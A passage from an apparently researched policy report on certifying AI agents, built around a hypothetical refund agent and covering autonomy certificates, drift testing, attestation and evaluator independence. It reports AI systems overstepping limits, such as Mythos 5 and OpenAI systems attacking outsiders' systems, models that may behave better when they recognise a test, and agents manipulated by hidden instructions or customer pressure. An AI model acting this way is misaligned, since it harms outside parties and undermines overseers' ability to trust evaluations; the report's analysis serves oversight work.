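*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a narrower "autonomy certificate", which sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The five levels depend on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer would submit the agent to a third party with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the chosen level. The third party would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would require renewal, which could be quicker for minor changes.

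This covers roughly the first part of *S*(*D*). An agent could stay at its certified level and still pay every customer who threatens a bad review. The levels also don't fit the shop well, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop that is the customer, whose approval of a refund is no safeguard.

Their suggested test also doesn't measure whether an agent asks for help. The agent first works alone, and then a user gives it more and more help until it reaches a required success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. A refund agent that pays the wrong people without consulting anyone would fail the first round and could end up with a lower autonomy level than a competent one. A certifier should record separately how much help the agent needs and whether it asks for any.

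### Changes that end a certificate

Hsu and colleagues attach to each profile a machine-readable list of changes that void it, require partial retesting or have no effect. They leave open which changes belong where. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

| Change | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model version | Void until retested | Any tested behaviour may have changed |
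| The shop raises the limit to $500 | Void | The agent has wider permissions and more to lose |
| The agent gains a tool for issuing gift cards | Void | It can give away value in a new way |
| The agent gains a read-only parcel tracker | Partial retest | It may misread the new data or follow instructions hidden in it |
| The shop rewrites the refund policy in the prompt | Partial retest, or full if the rules change | The correct answers may be different |
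| A different manager becomes the accountable owner | Void until the new owner signs | Someone else now answers for the agent |
| The shop changes the colour of its chat window | None | The agent never receives this information |

Even a small change to a prompt may affect an agent's behavior, since adding one statement sharply reduced a model's shortcuts in peralice's experiment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the operator of a tool server can also widen an agent's powers by changing what a tool does, even if the shop hasn't altered any code.

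The shop may never learn of a change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. An effect that averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 was zero in all eight runs in June, under the same protocol and model name. The paper attributes this to a silent update. This is only one case, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, though ordinary randomness in the model's output could explain that.

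Because some changes go unnoticed, a certificate also needs an expiry date. In both worked examples by Hsu and colleagues, the certificate lasts one month, which is stricter than the quarterly retesting in AIUC-1, an existing standard for agents. They also consider revoking every profile automatically after a set number of days unless someone validates it again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a similar rule in DO-330, a standard for software tools used in aviation, under which approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds. In June 2026 the paper found no AI governance document that stated when its own claims would expire.

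*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would reduce an agent's certified score gradually by multiplying it by *e*^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time since certification. At a decay rate *λ* of 0.01 per day, a score of 0.90 counts as 0.67 after 30 days. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, although the paper describes it as slow at first and faster later. A gradual decline is also harder to act on than an expiry date, because a payment company has to either accept the agent or refuse it. The paper also proposes a more practical measure, random spot checks that become more likely the longer an agent goes without one.

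A certificate can be withdrawn even if the agent has not changed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) includes serious incidents, evidence that turns out to be inaccurate, and new thresholds from a regulator among its grounds for withdrawal.

### Measuring drift

Suppose the developer updates the model and the evaluator repeats the 200 conversations. The agent now pays improperly in eight of them instead of three, so the rate has gone from 1.5% to 4.0%. The standard error of the difference is

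SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

which is about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 5.7. The evaluator can't conclude that the agent has got worse, and certainly can't conclude that it hasn't. With 800 conversations before and after and the same two rates, the margin would be 1.6 points and the rise would be clear. (The formula is rough when failures are this rare.)

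The evaluator should work out in advance how small a change the test could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. At the rates above, that is 4.6 points with 200 conversations and 2.3 with 800, because halving the detectable change takes four times as many conversations. A shop that can tolerate a failure rate of 1% would get very little reassurance from a retest that finds "no significant change" in 200 conversations.

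Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and its spread shows how much apparent drift is noise. This matters for a simple statistic suggested by *RADE* (2026), the share of requests on which the outcome changed between versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is version *t*'s outcome for request *x*, such as paying or refusing. Suppose the two versions of the refund agent each pay in three of 200 conversations, with no overlap. *D* is then 6/200, or 3%. If the payments occur at random, two runs of the old version would also differ by about 3%, so this result isn't evidence of drift. *D* is still useful for finding conversations that someone should read.

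To test the method, Kaplan deliberately caused drift in two small open models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When 75% of the advice was harmful and Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by 1.2 points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the rate fell by 30.4 points. A shop that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that the certifier never saw. The certificate should state the reasoning setting and become void if that setting changes. Larger commercial models might not behave this way, and ordinary updates are unlikely to resemble training on harmful medical advice.

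An average can also stay the same while individual results change. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of that change, and counts anything beyond 1.96 as reliable. Cacioli asked two versions of a small Llama model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. Among questions where a change was detectable, it did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%.

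Those percentages may overstate the movement, because the paper's counts of changed questions don't all agree and some of the pattern is regression to the mean. In a second pair of models, chance could explain the number of deteriorations. But an update could similarly make the refund agent firmer with supposed lawyers and softer with grieving customers, and these changes could cancel out, leaving the total at 1.5%. The evaluator should compare the versions separately for each kind of pressure and run each conversation several times, because in Cacioli's study a single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes.

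Reusing the old conversations allows a precise comparison, but the developer may have trained on them by then. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. For scheduled checks, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) gives a clear rule, though it covers the vocabulary agents share, not their conduct. The auditor draws a new sample from recent events and withdraws certification if the upper limit of the error rate exceeds a threshold. The shop could apply this to refunds, with a sample large enough that a good agent wouldn't fail just because the estimate was imprecise.

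### Is this the agent that passed?

Suppose a payment company carries out refunds only for certified agents. When software sends it an instruction and presents the refund agent's certificate, the company needs to know whether that software is the agent that was certified, in the same configuration.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three things the company would need. *Identity binding* links the agent to a person or company that the law can reach, as a number plate links a car to its owner. *Certification infrastructure* lets people make, check and revoke claims about the agent, such as which tools it has. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of the agent and carries its certificates. The paper leaves open how to confirm that a certificate belongs to the copy someone is dealing with.

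Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, have built a partial answer. Much of it relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file or text that changes if even one character does. The payment company would check the following:

1. The agent has signed its request with a private key that matches its certificate.
2. An authority that the company trusts issued the certificate, and only for its own organisation.
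3. The certificate has not expired and nobody has revoked it.
4. The agent's current model, tools and prompt hash match the approved record.

In simulated attacks on agents built on five models, the full system stopped 84% of attempts, compared with 43% without it. The fourth check made the clearest difference. It caught every swapped model, while the system without defences caught none, and it raised detection of replaced prompts from 27% to 100%.

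These results come from a simulation in which the check ran inside the same program as the agent, so no outside company had to prove what it was running. The system also ran the check only when a request first arrived, and did not check the agents that the request reached later. Nguyen and Husain tested revocation only for a whole organisation.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) puts a hash of the full tool list inside the certificate. Adding the gift-card tool would change the hash, and the payment company would refuse access until someone authorised the agent again. A new customer message or memory would not change the hash. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the operator could change how the tool works without changing the hash.

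The model is the hardest part to check because the developer usually runs it on its own servers. The company could compare the model's name, but the GPT-4o case suggests that a name is not enough. It could instead replay recorded requests and compare the answers. Zhou's bound on the remaining divergence after *n* matching replays is 1 − *α*^(1/*n*). With *α* = 0.05 and 300 replays, this is about 1%, the same limit as for 300 clean test conversations. Replay works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time, and reproducibility varied 5.8-fold across the nine models Zhou tested.

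Another option is *hardware attestation*, in which a secure chip signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends this because an agent can hold valid credentials while running a compromised model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) also links each recorded outcome to the measured state of the machine, but so far only with a stand-in for the model. After a disputed refund, such a record could show which version had paid it, but not whether the payment was proper.

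All these checks cover the agent's components. An agent that passes every one may still pay more improper refunds than it did last month, because customers have found wording that gets them approved. A genuine certificate may also be based on little testing. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

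The payment company has to learn of a revocation quickly. If it downloads the list of revoked certificates once a day, an agent that the certifier suspends in the morning could keep paying refunds until night. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes publishing each revocation in a tamper-evident public log, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so a certifier can stop an agent without deleting its records.

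Quick suspension has a drawback if access depends on the certificate. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that a platform may exclude an agent without a certificate, but may not refuse a certified one merely because it is automated. Under such a rule, a mistaken suspension would shut the agent out of accounts its users are entitled to use.

### Agents built on a shared platform

Many companies build agents on a shared internal platform. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents this way. Testing each agent from scratch would be slow, and a fault in the platform could affect every agent built on it without appearing in any one agent's profile.

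The proposed Platform Baseline Profile sets a ceiling for every agent on the platform by limiting how autonomous an agent may be, which actions are technically possible and which data each session can reach. One counterexample is enough to disprove the profile. An assessor could verify the platform once, and each agent's own profile would refer to the result. If the platform's profile becomes void, so do all the profiles that depend on it.

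For a refund agent, the platform could guarantee the $200 cap and keep other customers' records out of reach, but it couldn't guarantee good judgement below the cap. Hsu and colleagues would allow agents on a verified platform to have Level 1 profiles, which are produced without running the agent. That may be enough for an agent that drafts memos, but the refund agent would still need its own test with insistent customers.

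### Certified agents in combination

Two agents that are each safe alone can cause harm together. Suppose one of the shop's agents can correct delivery dates and the refund agent can make payments, but neither can do both. A customer persuades the first to change a delivery date from 1 March to 20 March, and the refund agent, given that date, correctly pays a claim for late delivery. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a minimal example that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it by combining their capabilities. Testing agents one by one therefore can't, in general, guarantee that they are safe together, though the proof doesn't show how often such combinations occur.

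Adding a second agent to check the first may also help less than expected, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If each agent missed 5% of improper claims and their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which three agents sorted cases together, and joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would have been if the errors were independent. At that ratio, the shop's two agents would both miss about 0.9% of improper claims.

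Hsu and colleagues treat a group of agents as one deployment. Its profile records how the agents communicate and what each may delegate, and a new delegation path voids it. This works if the shop owns all the agents, but not if a customer sends an agent to claim the refund, since the shop can't test every agent its customers might use. The shop could at least have its evaluator use agents from several developers to play some of the insistent customers, and list any kind of agent it didn't test as outside the operating domain.

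## How duties are divided among developers, deployers, evaluators and regulators

If a shop's refund agent is persuaded to pay forty people it shouldn't have, the shop will ask who should have caught the weakness. The developer can reply that it never claimed the model was fit for handling refunds. The evaluator ran the scenarios it had agreed to run, and the certifier applied its published standard. Each may have done its job properly, even though a necessary task was left undone. Organisations that test people have faced this problem for decades, because the company that writes a test is often not the one that uses it.

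### Duties in human testing

The main American reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes it jointly with the national associations of psychologists and education researchers. The current edition dates from 2014, and a joint committee is working on the next one.

The Standards divide the work of validation between the test developer and the test user. The developer states what the test measures, in which population and how to interpret the scores, and supplies evidence for that interpretation. The developer must also warn users against any likely use that nobody has checked. The user, who chooses the test and acts on the scores, judges whether the evidence is good enough and whether it applies locally. Those who administer the test must follow its standard procedure, record any departure from it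 and keep the test items secure.

Under the Standards, if someone uses the scores in a way that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation", with new evidence if necessary. A mathematics test may be good at placing students in next year's course but a poor basis for evaluating their teachers. A school that uses it to evaluate teachers has to supply the evidence, even though it did not write the test. The Standards treat "the validity of the test" as an incorrect phrase because evidence supports only a particular interpretation for a particular purpose.

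Suppose the shop chooses its agent by Gray Swan's cheating rate. The Standards would require Gray Swan to support the claim that the rate measures cheating on the kinds of task it covers, and the shop to show that the rate is informative about refunds. The Standards also require test developers to give cautions like Contreras's warning against using the language-model questionnaire for certification. A certifier that ignored this warning would bear the full burden of justifying that use.

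Some of the other rules fit agents surprisingly well. Anyone who recommends interpreting a profile has to show that its separate scores are distinct and reliable, which nobody has done for the Mindprint. Anyone who says that coaching hardly affects a test has to document how much it changes scores, and for an agent, coaching would include training toward the test. Validity studies should point out conditions that differ from ordinary use and could affect the scores, such as simulated customers who are more polite than real ones.

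Duties are harder to divide when the candidate is an agent rather than a human, for two reasons. First, a human candidate is responsible for not cheating, but an agent can't take on a duty, so this one passes to the developer, which decides what goes into the training data. Second, secrecy is a bigger problem because a commercial agent is itself proprietary, and often the test is too. NCME's *Testing Standards* describes how the 2014 edition considered the tension between proprietary algorithms and the user's need to evaluate them, a concern that arose from tools such as automated essay scoring.

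### The same duties for agents

The table adapts the human roles to agents. It is a proposal, since no law or scheme divides the duties in exactly this way. The last column lists duties that none of the schemes described below clearly assigns to anyone.

| Role | Must know | Must do | Must disclose | Duty without a clear holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What went into training and how the model generally behaves | Test before release and keep test items out of training | Known faults, new versions, any training on written reasoning | Warning every deployer before a small update |
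| Test author | Which construct the items measure, and in which models and languages | Try out the items, gather validity evidence, replace leaked items | Intended uses, margins of error, unsupported uses | Validating a general test for one particular job |
| Evaluator | The deployment's real instructions, tools and permissions | Run the tests as designed and check the graders | All runs, including repeated attempts | Comparing test results with later conduct |
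| Certifier | How much harm each failure does in this job | Fix the cut score in advance, decide, withdraw certificates | Scope, expiry date and limits | Estimating how many of its certificates are false passes |
| Accreditation body | What competent behavioural testing involves | Inspect evaluators and certifiers | Whom it has accredited, and for which work | Checking skill in measuring agents' dispositions |
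| Deployer | Its customers, its permissions and its losses | Keep to the certified conditions, monitor, stop the agent | Incidents and changes to the set-up | Returning payment records to the test author |
| Regulator | Which harms fall on people outside the contract | Set minimums, investigate, order a stop | Its rules and findings | Deciding which jobs outside existing high-risk lists need an independent test |

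One organisation often has several of these roles. Gray Swan, for instance, is both test author and evaluator for its tracker. The *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers*, a statement for people who sit tests, advises the parties to make clear who is responsible for each part when the developer and the user are different. The shop could do this in its contracts by copying the table and naming the responsible party in each row.

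Without such a contract, relying parties have little evidence to rely on. Hsu and colleagues point out that a bank's customers, board and examiners currently depend on the bank's own description of its agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The payment company in the earlier example could therefore confirm that it was dealing with the certified agent and still not know whom to hold to account. The certificate needs to name a responsible person or company, like the accountable owner named in the Agent Reliability Profile.

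Contracts should describe the developer's duties in the most detail, because nobody else can perform them. An evaluator can look for signs that a model has memorised a test, but only the developer can check the training data. A deployer may notice that its agent has changed, but it has to ask the developer whether the model was updated.

### Who validates the test for the job?

The most important unassigned duty is to show that a general test predicts how an agent will behave in a particular job. The Standards would assign this duty to the test user, but certification splits that role among three parties. The evaluator chooses the test, the certifier interprets the scores and the shop acts on the result, so each can assume that another has checked.

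The shop knows the job best, but it can't check the test alone. It can use its payment records to tell whether the test was too lenient for its agent, but with only one agent, it can't tell whether agents with better scores pay fewer wrongful refunds.

Checking whether a certification test predicts failures in use requires data from many deployments. Suppose a certifier tests the refund agents of 20 shops and then collects three months of payment records from each. If the failure rate in the test has a correlation of 0.40 with the rate of wrongful refunds in use, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the test might have no predictive value. With 100 shops and the same correlation, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55, which would be useful evidence. But shops mostly use agents that passed, so the records would include few very bad agents and would probably make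 the test look less predictive than it is.

The certifier therefore seems best placed to take on this duty. It publicly claims that the agent is fit for the job, and it has enough clients to collect the data. The shops would have to agree to share their payment records. Each shop would still need to check that its own case is similar, because the Standards allow evidence from comparable settings to support a local decision but leave the user to judge how comparable the settings are. For example, a shop whose customers write mainly in Polish could not rely on records from 100 English-speaking shops.

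### AIUC-1 and the accountants

The private scheme closest to this is AIUC-1, a standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, it covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks, and combines adversarial testing with a structured audit. BSI audits the operational controls, meaning the applicant's policies, processes and governance. In the shop, BSI would check whether someone is responsible for the $200 limit and reviews incidents, while the adversarial tests would cover how the agent responds to the furious lawyer.

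BSI advertises that American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies have accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so the accreditations are relevant to the audit, but they don't show that anyone has checked how well the scheme measures an agent's behaviour.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, teamed with AIUC on an AI assurance certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants assess a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, welcomes the pairing in *the giant loophole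 in the White House AI deal* because it combines established assurance practice with technical tests of the agents themselves.

Under AIUC-1's quarterly retesting, a harmful model update that arrives at a random point in the quarter would go untested for six or seven weeks on average. The shop would have to monitor its own payments in the meantime.

### The White House accord

The US government has concentrated on the developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should establish for their most advanced models:

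1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

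The accord allocates duties inside a company more clearly than most schemes do. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. It also does not define the assessor's qualifications or independence, and Desai objects that two developers could therefore both keep the promise through assessments that differ greatly in rigour.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would audit against, and no date is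 set for the auditors to finish.

None of this covers the instructions, tools and limits that the shop has added.

A separate federal programme tests the models themselves. *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The order explicitly does not create a licence or a condition for deployment, but PYMNTS expects that banks may come to treat the test as a seal of inspection. Under the Standards, that would be a new use of the test. A test of how well a model can attack computer systems does not support letting it handle a bank's customers, so a bank that relied on it would have to supply the evidence for that use.

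Some staff at American banks do work similar to this kind of validation. In model risk management, people who did not build a model check its assumptions and compare its predictions with what happened. But Hsu and colleagues report that SR 26-2, the guidance the federal banking agencies issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. A bank must still manage the risks of its agents under its general duties, but it can't assume that this established process will cover its agents.

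### British and European rules

The UK has tried to build a market for outside checks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. Independent firms were a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap said that developers, deployers and third parties can all carry out assurance, and that third parties are particularly needed where a firm lacks the skills in-house. It promised to support the profession, including through work on a voluntary code of ethics and the skills assessors need, but did not oblige anyone to buy an assessment.

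The European Union's AI Act does have the force of law. It calls the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it at work the *deployer*. Their heaviest duties concern a list of high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring:

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, documents the system, designs it for human oversight, tests it against thresholds fixed in advance | Assigns competent people to oversee it |
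| During use | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months |

The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose, which is the closest these laws come to requiring a job-specific cut score. Blycha and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse would presumably include pressure from a dishonest applicant.

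These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limits, and those with the most powerful models must also test them adversarially. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

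The refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so a shop in the EU would mainly need to make sure customers know they are writing to a machine. That could change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments. Judging people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and a company that puts an ordinary system to such a use becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. This is much the same rule as in the Standards, which require whoever changes the purpose to justify the change.

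### Does any scheme require psychometric evidence?

None of these arrangements has published terms that require a certifier to define a construct, report the reliability of a score or show that the score predicts conduct on the job.

AIUC-1 probably comes closest in practice, because its adversarial tests produce records of what an agent does under pressure. A psychometrician could use these records if the testers varied one kind of pressure at a time and kept a calm baseline. The accord calls for companies to monitor alignment but does not specify a measurement. Under the AI Act, a simple failure rate could serve as the threshold.

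An evaluator can add psychometric evidence to any of these schemes, but would have to persuade a client to pay for it even though the client would get the same certificate without it.

### Who should lead?

Developers know their models best and can fix a fault once for every company that rents the model. They also have important information that outsiders can't get from public sources. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The obvious objection to self-policing is that a developer decides which tests to run and loses sales when its model fails one.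 Anthropic has given staff of the non-profit evaluator METR employee-like access to the company, which suggests that it doesn't expect its own word to be enough.

*Private certifiers and evaluators.* They can specialise in one trade, retest often and compare agents from rival developers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators working inside a developer can examine risks that tests from outside can't reach, such as how the company monitors its own agents, and recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. The open letter AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, wants each developer to admit several evaluating organisations and let them publish their disagreements. That would give readers some idea of how far a result depends on who did the testing. The trouble is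 that the methods are immature. AI systems are changing faster than the means of evaluating them, as Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out, and a skilled and honest evaluator may still certify an agent with last year's test. (Who pays the evaluator is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

Insurers have a reason to want accurate certificates, because they lose money when a certificate is wrong. In the earlier example, the agent paid improperly in 1.5% of test conversations but 5.75% of real ones. If 200 customers a day press for an improper refund of $200, the expected loss is $600 a day based on the test rate and $2,300 based on the real one. An insurer that had set its premium by the test would lose $1,700 a day and would soon want a better test. Its claims files would also contain the job records that validation needs.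 However, an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If the agent wrongly refuses honest customers, or is ruder to those who write in broken English, the shop makes no claim and the insurer has no reason to object. It might even prefer an agent that refuses nearly everyone. For rare disasters, an insurer may have no claims to learn from until one has already happened.

Professional bodies can bind their members to the same rules whoever employs them, and can expel those who break them. Desai makes this case for the assurance profession, which has spent decades developing standards of competence and independence in financial reporting and cybersecurity. Psychologists could make much the same case about measurement. But accountants are experts in controls and psychologists in people, and measuring an agent takes some of both kinds of expertise, as well as knowledge of how language models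 work. Professional standards also change slowly, while the models that certifiers have to test change within months. The previous edition of the testing Standards appeared in 1999 and the current one in 2014, eight years before chatbots came into general use.

Only a government can compel a developer to open its records or order an agent to stop, and only a government acts for people who never signed a contract with anyone involved. The victims when Mythos 5 broke into outsiders' systems, for example, were not customers, so they could not have asked to see a certificate. The main worry is political control of the results. The US centre that tests advanced models, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy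 makes such influence harder to detect. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from AI policy advocates, urged the president in September to publish the framework for reviewing new models and objected to a confidential process.

Whether a private certifier or the state should lead the evaluation probably depends on the harm. Wrongful refunds are frequent, cheap and easy to count, and the shop that suffers them also chose the agent. A private certifier could learn from its mistakes there within months, especially if an insurer shared its claims records, and a regulator would have little to add beyond requiring honest disclosure. But when an agent can break into a stranger's computer, the harm is too rare for anyone to learn from claims records, and the victim has no say in which certifier the deployer hires. The state then has the stronger case for leading, provided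 that it publishes its tests once they are no longer in use and ensures that the people who run them do not report to political officials.

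## Independence, competence and liability of those who certify

A certificate can mislead even when every test behind it was sound. The company that wants the certificate usually pays for it, decides what the evaluator tests, controls access to the system and can go to another assessor if it dislikes the result. Each of these arrangements can change the outcome without anyone cheating.

### How the client shapes an honest result

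Suppose the standard allows at most three improper payments in 200 test conversations. The refund agent makes three, each at a customer's fourth or fifth demand, and just passes. If the evaluator had ended each conversation after three demands, at the applicant's request, the agent would have been certified with a perfect score even though it sometimes makes improper payments to customers who keep asking.

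Switching assessors has the same effect as retaking a failed test. An agent that actually pays improperly in 3% of these conversations has about a 15% chance of passing one evaluation, and its chance of passing at least once rises to about 55% if its developer hires five evaluators in turn. Even if all five are honest, the developer can show customers only a passing report. A certifier can prevent this by accepting only tests that the applicant registered in advance.

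Payment can weaken an assessor's independence more gradually. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. That removes the most obvious incentive to report favourable results. But an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour, for instance by treating a voucher the agent issued without authorisation as good customer service.

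An evaluator also can't report on what it can't see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The developer can also withdraw an evaluator's access. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, whose July test had found Mythos 5 attacking outsiders. Anthropic has not explained the decision and may not have made it entirely for its own reasons, but AISI had no power to require access before release.

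Anthropic and AISI have also interpreted the same evidence differently. In replays of the July incident, Anthropic's newer models started the attack in 0–13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they recognised a test. AISI thinks this is unclear, since those models mention being evaluated far more often. A certifier that heard only from the developer would not know about this disagreement.

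A law that requires assessments doesn't necessarily solve these problems. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), a badly designed system can miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Avoiding all three failures is a reasonable minimum for any certification scheme. The centre's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law leaves employers considerable room to decide whether it applies to them. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found published audits from only 18.

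### Six evaluators at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI

In late 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both arrangements show how much control over an assessment a developer will give up, though neither leads to a certificate.

In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

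OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's assessors, each with its own scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
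| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Disclosure of the limits | METR can state whether redactions affected important findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

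Apollo Research has more time. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

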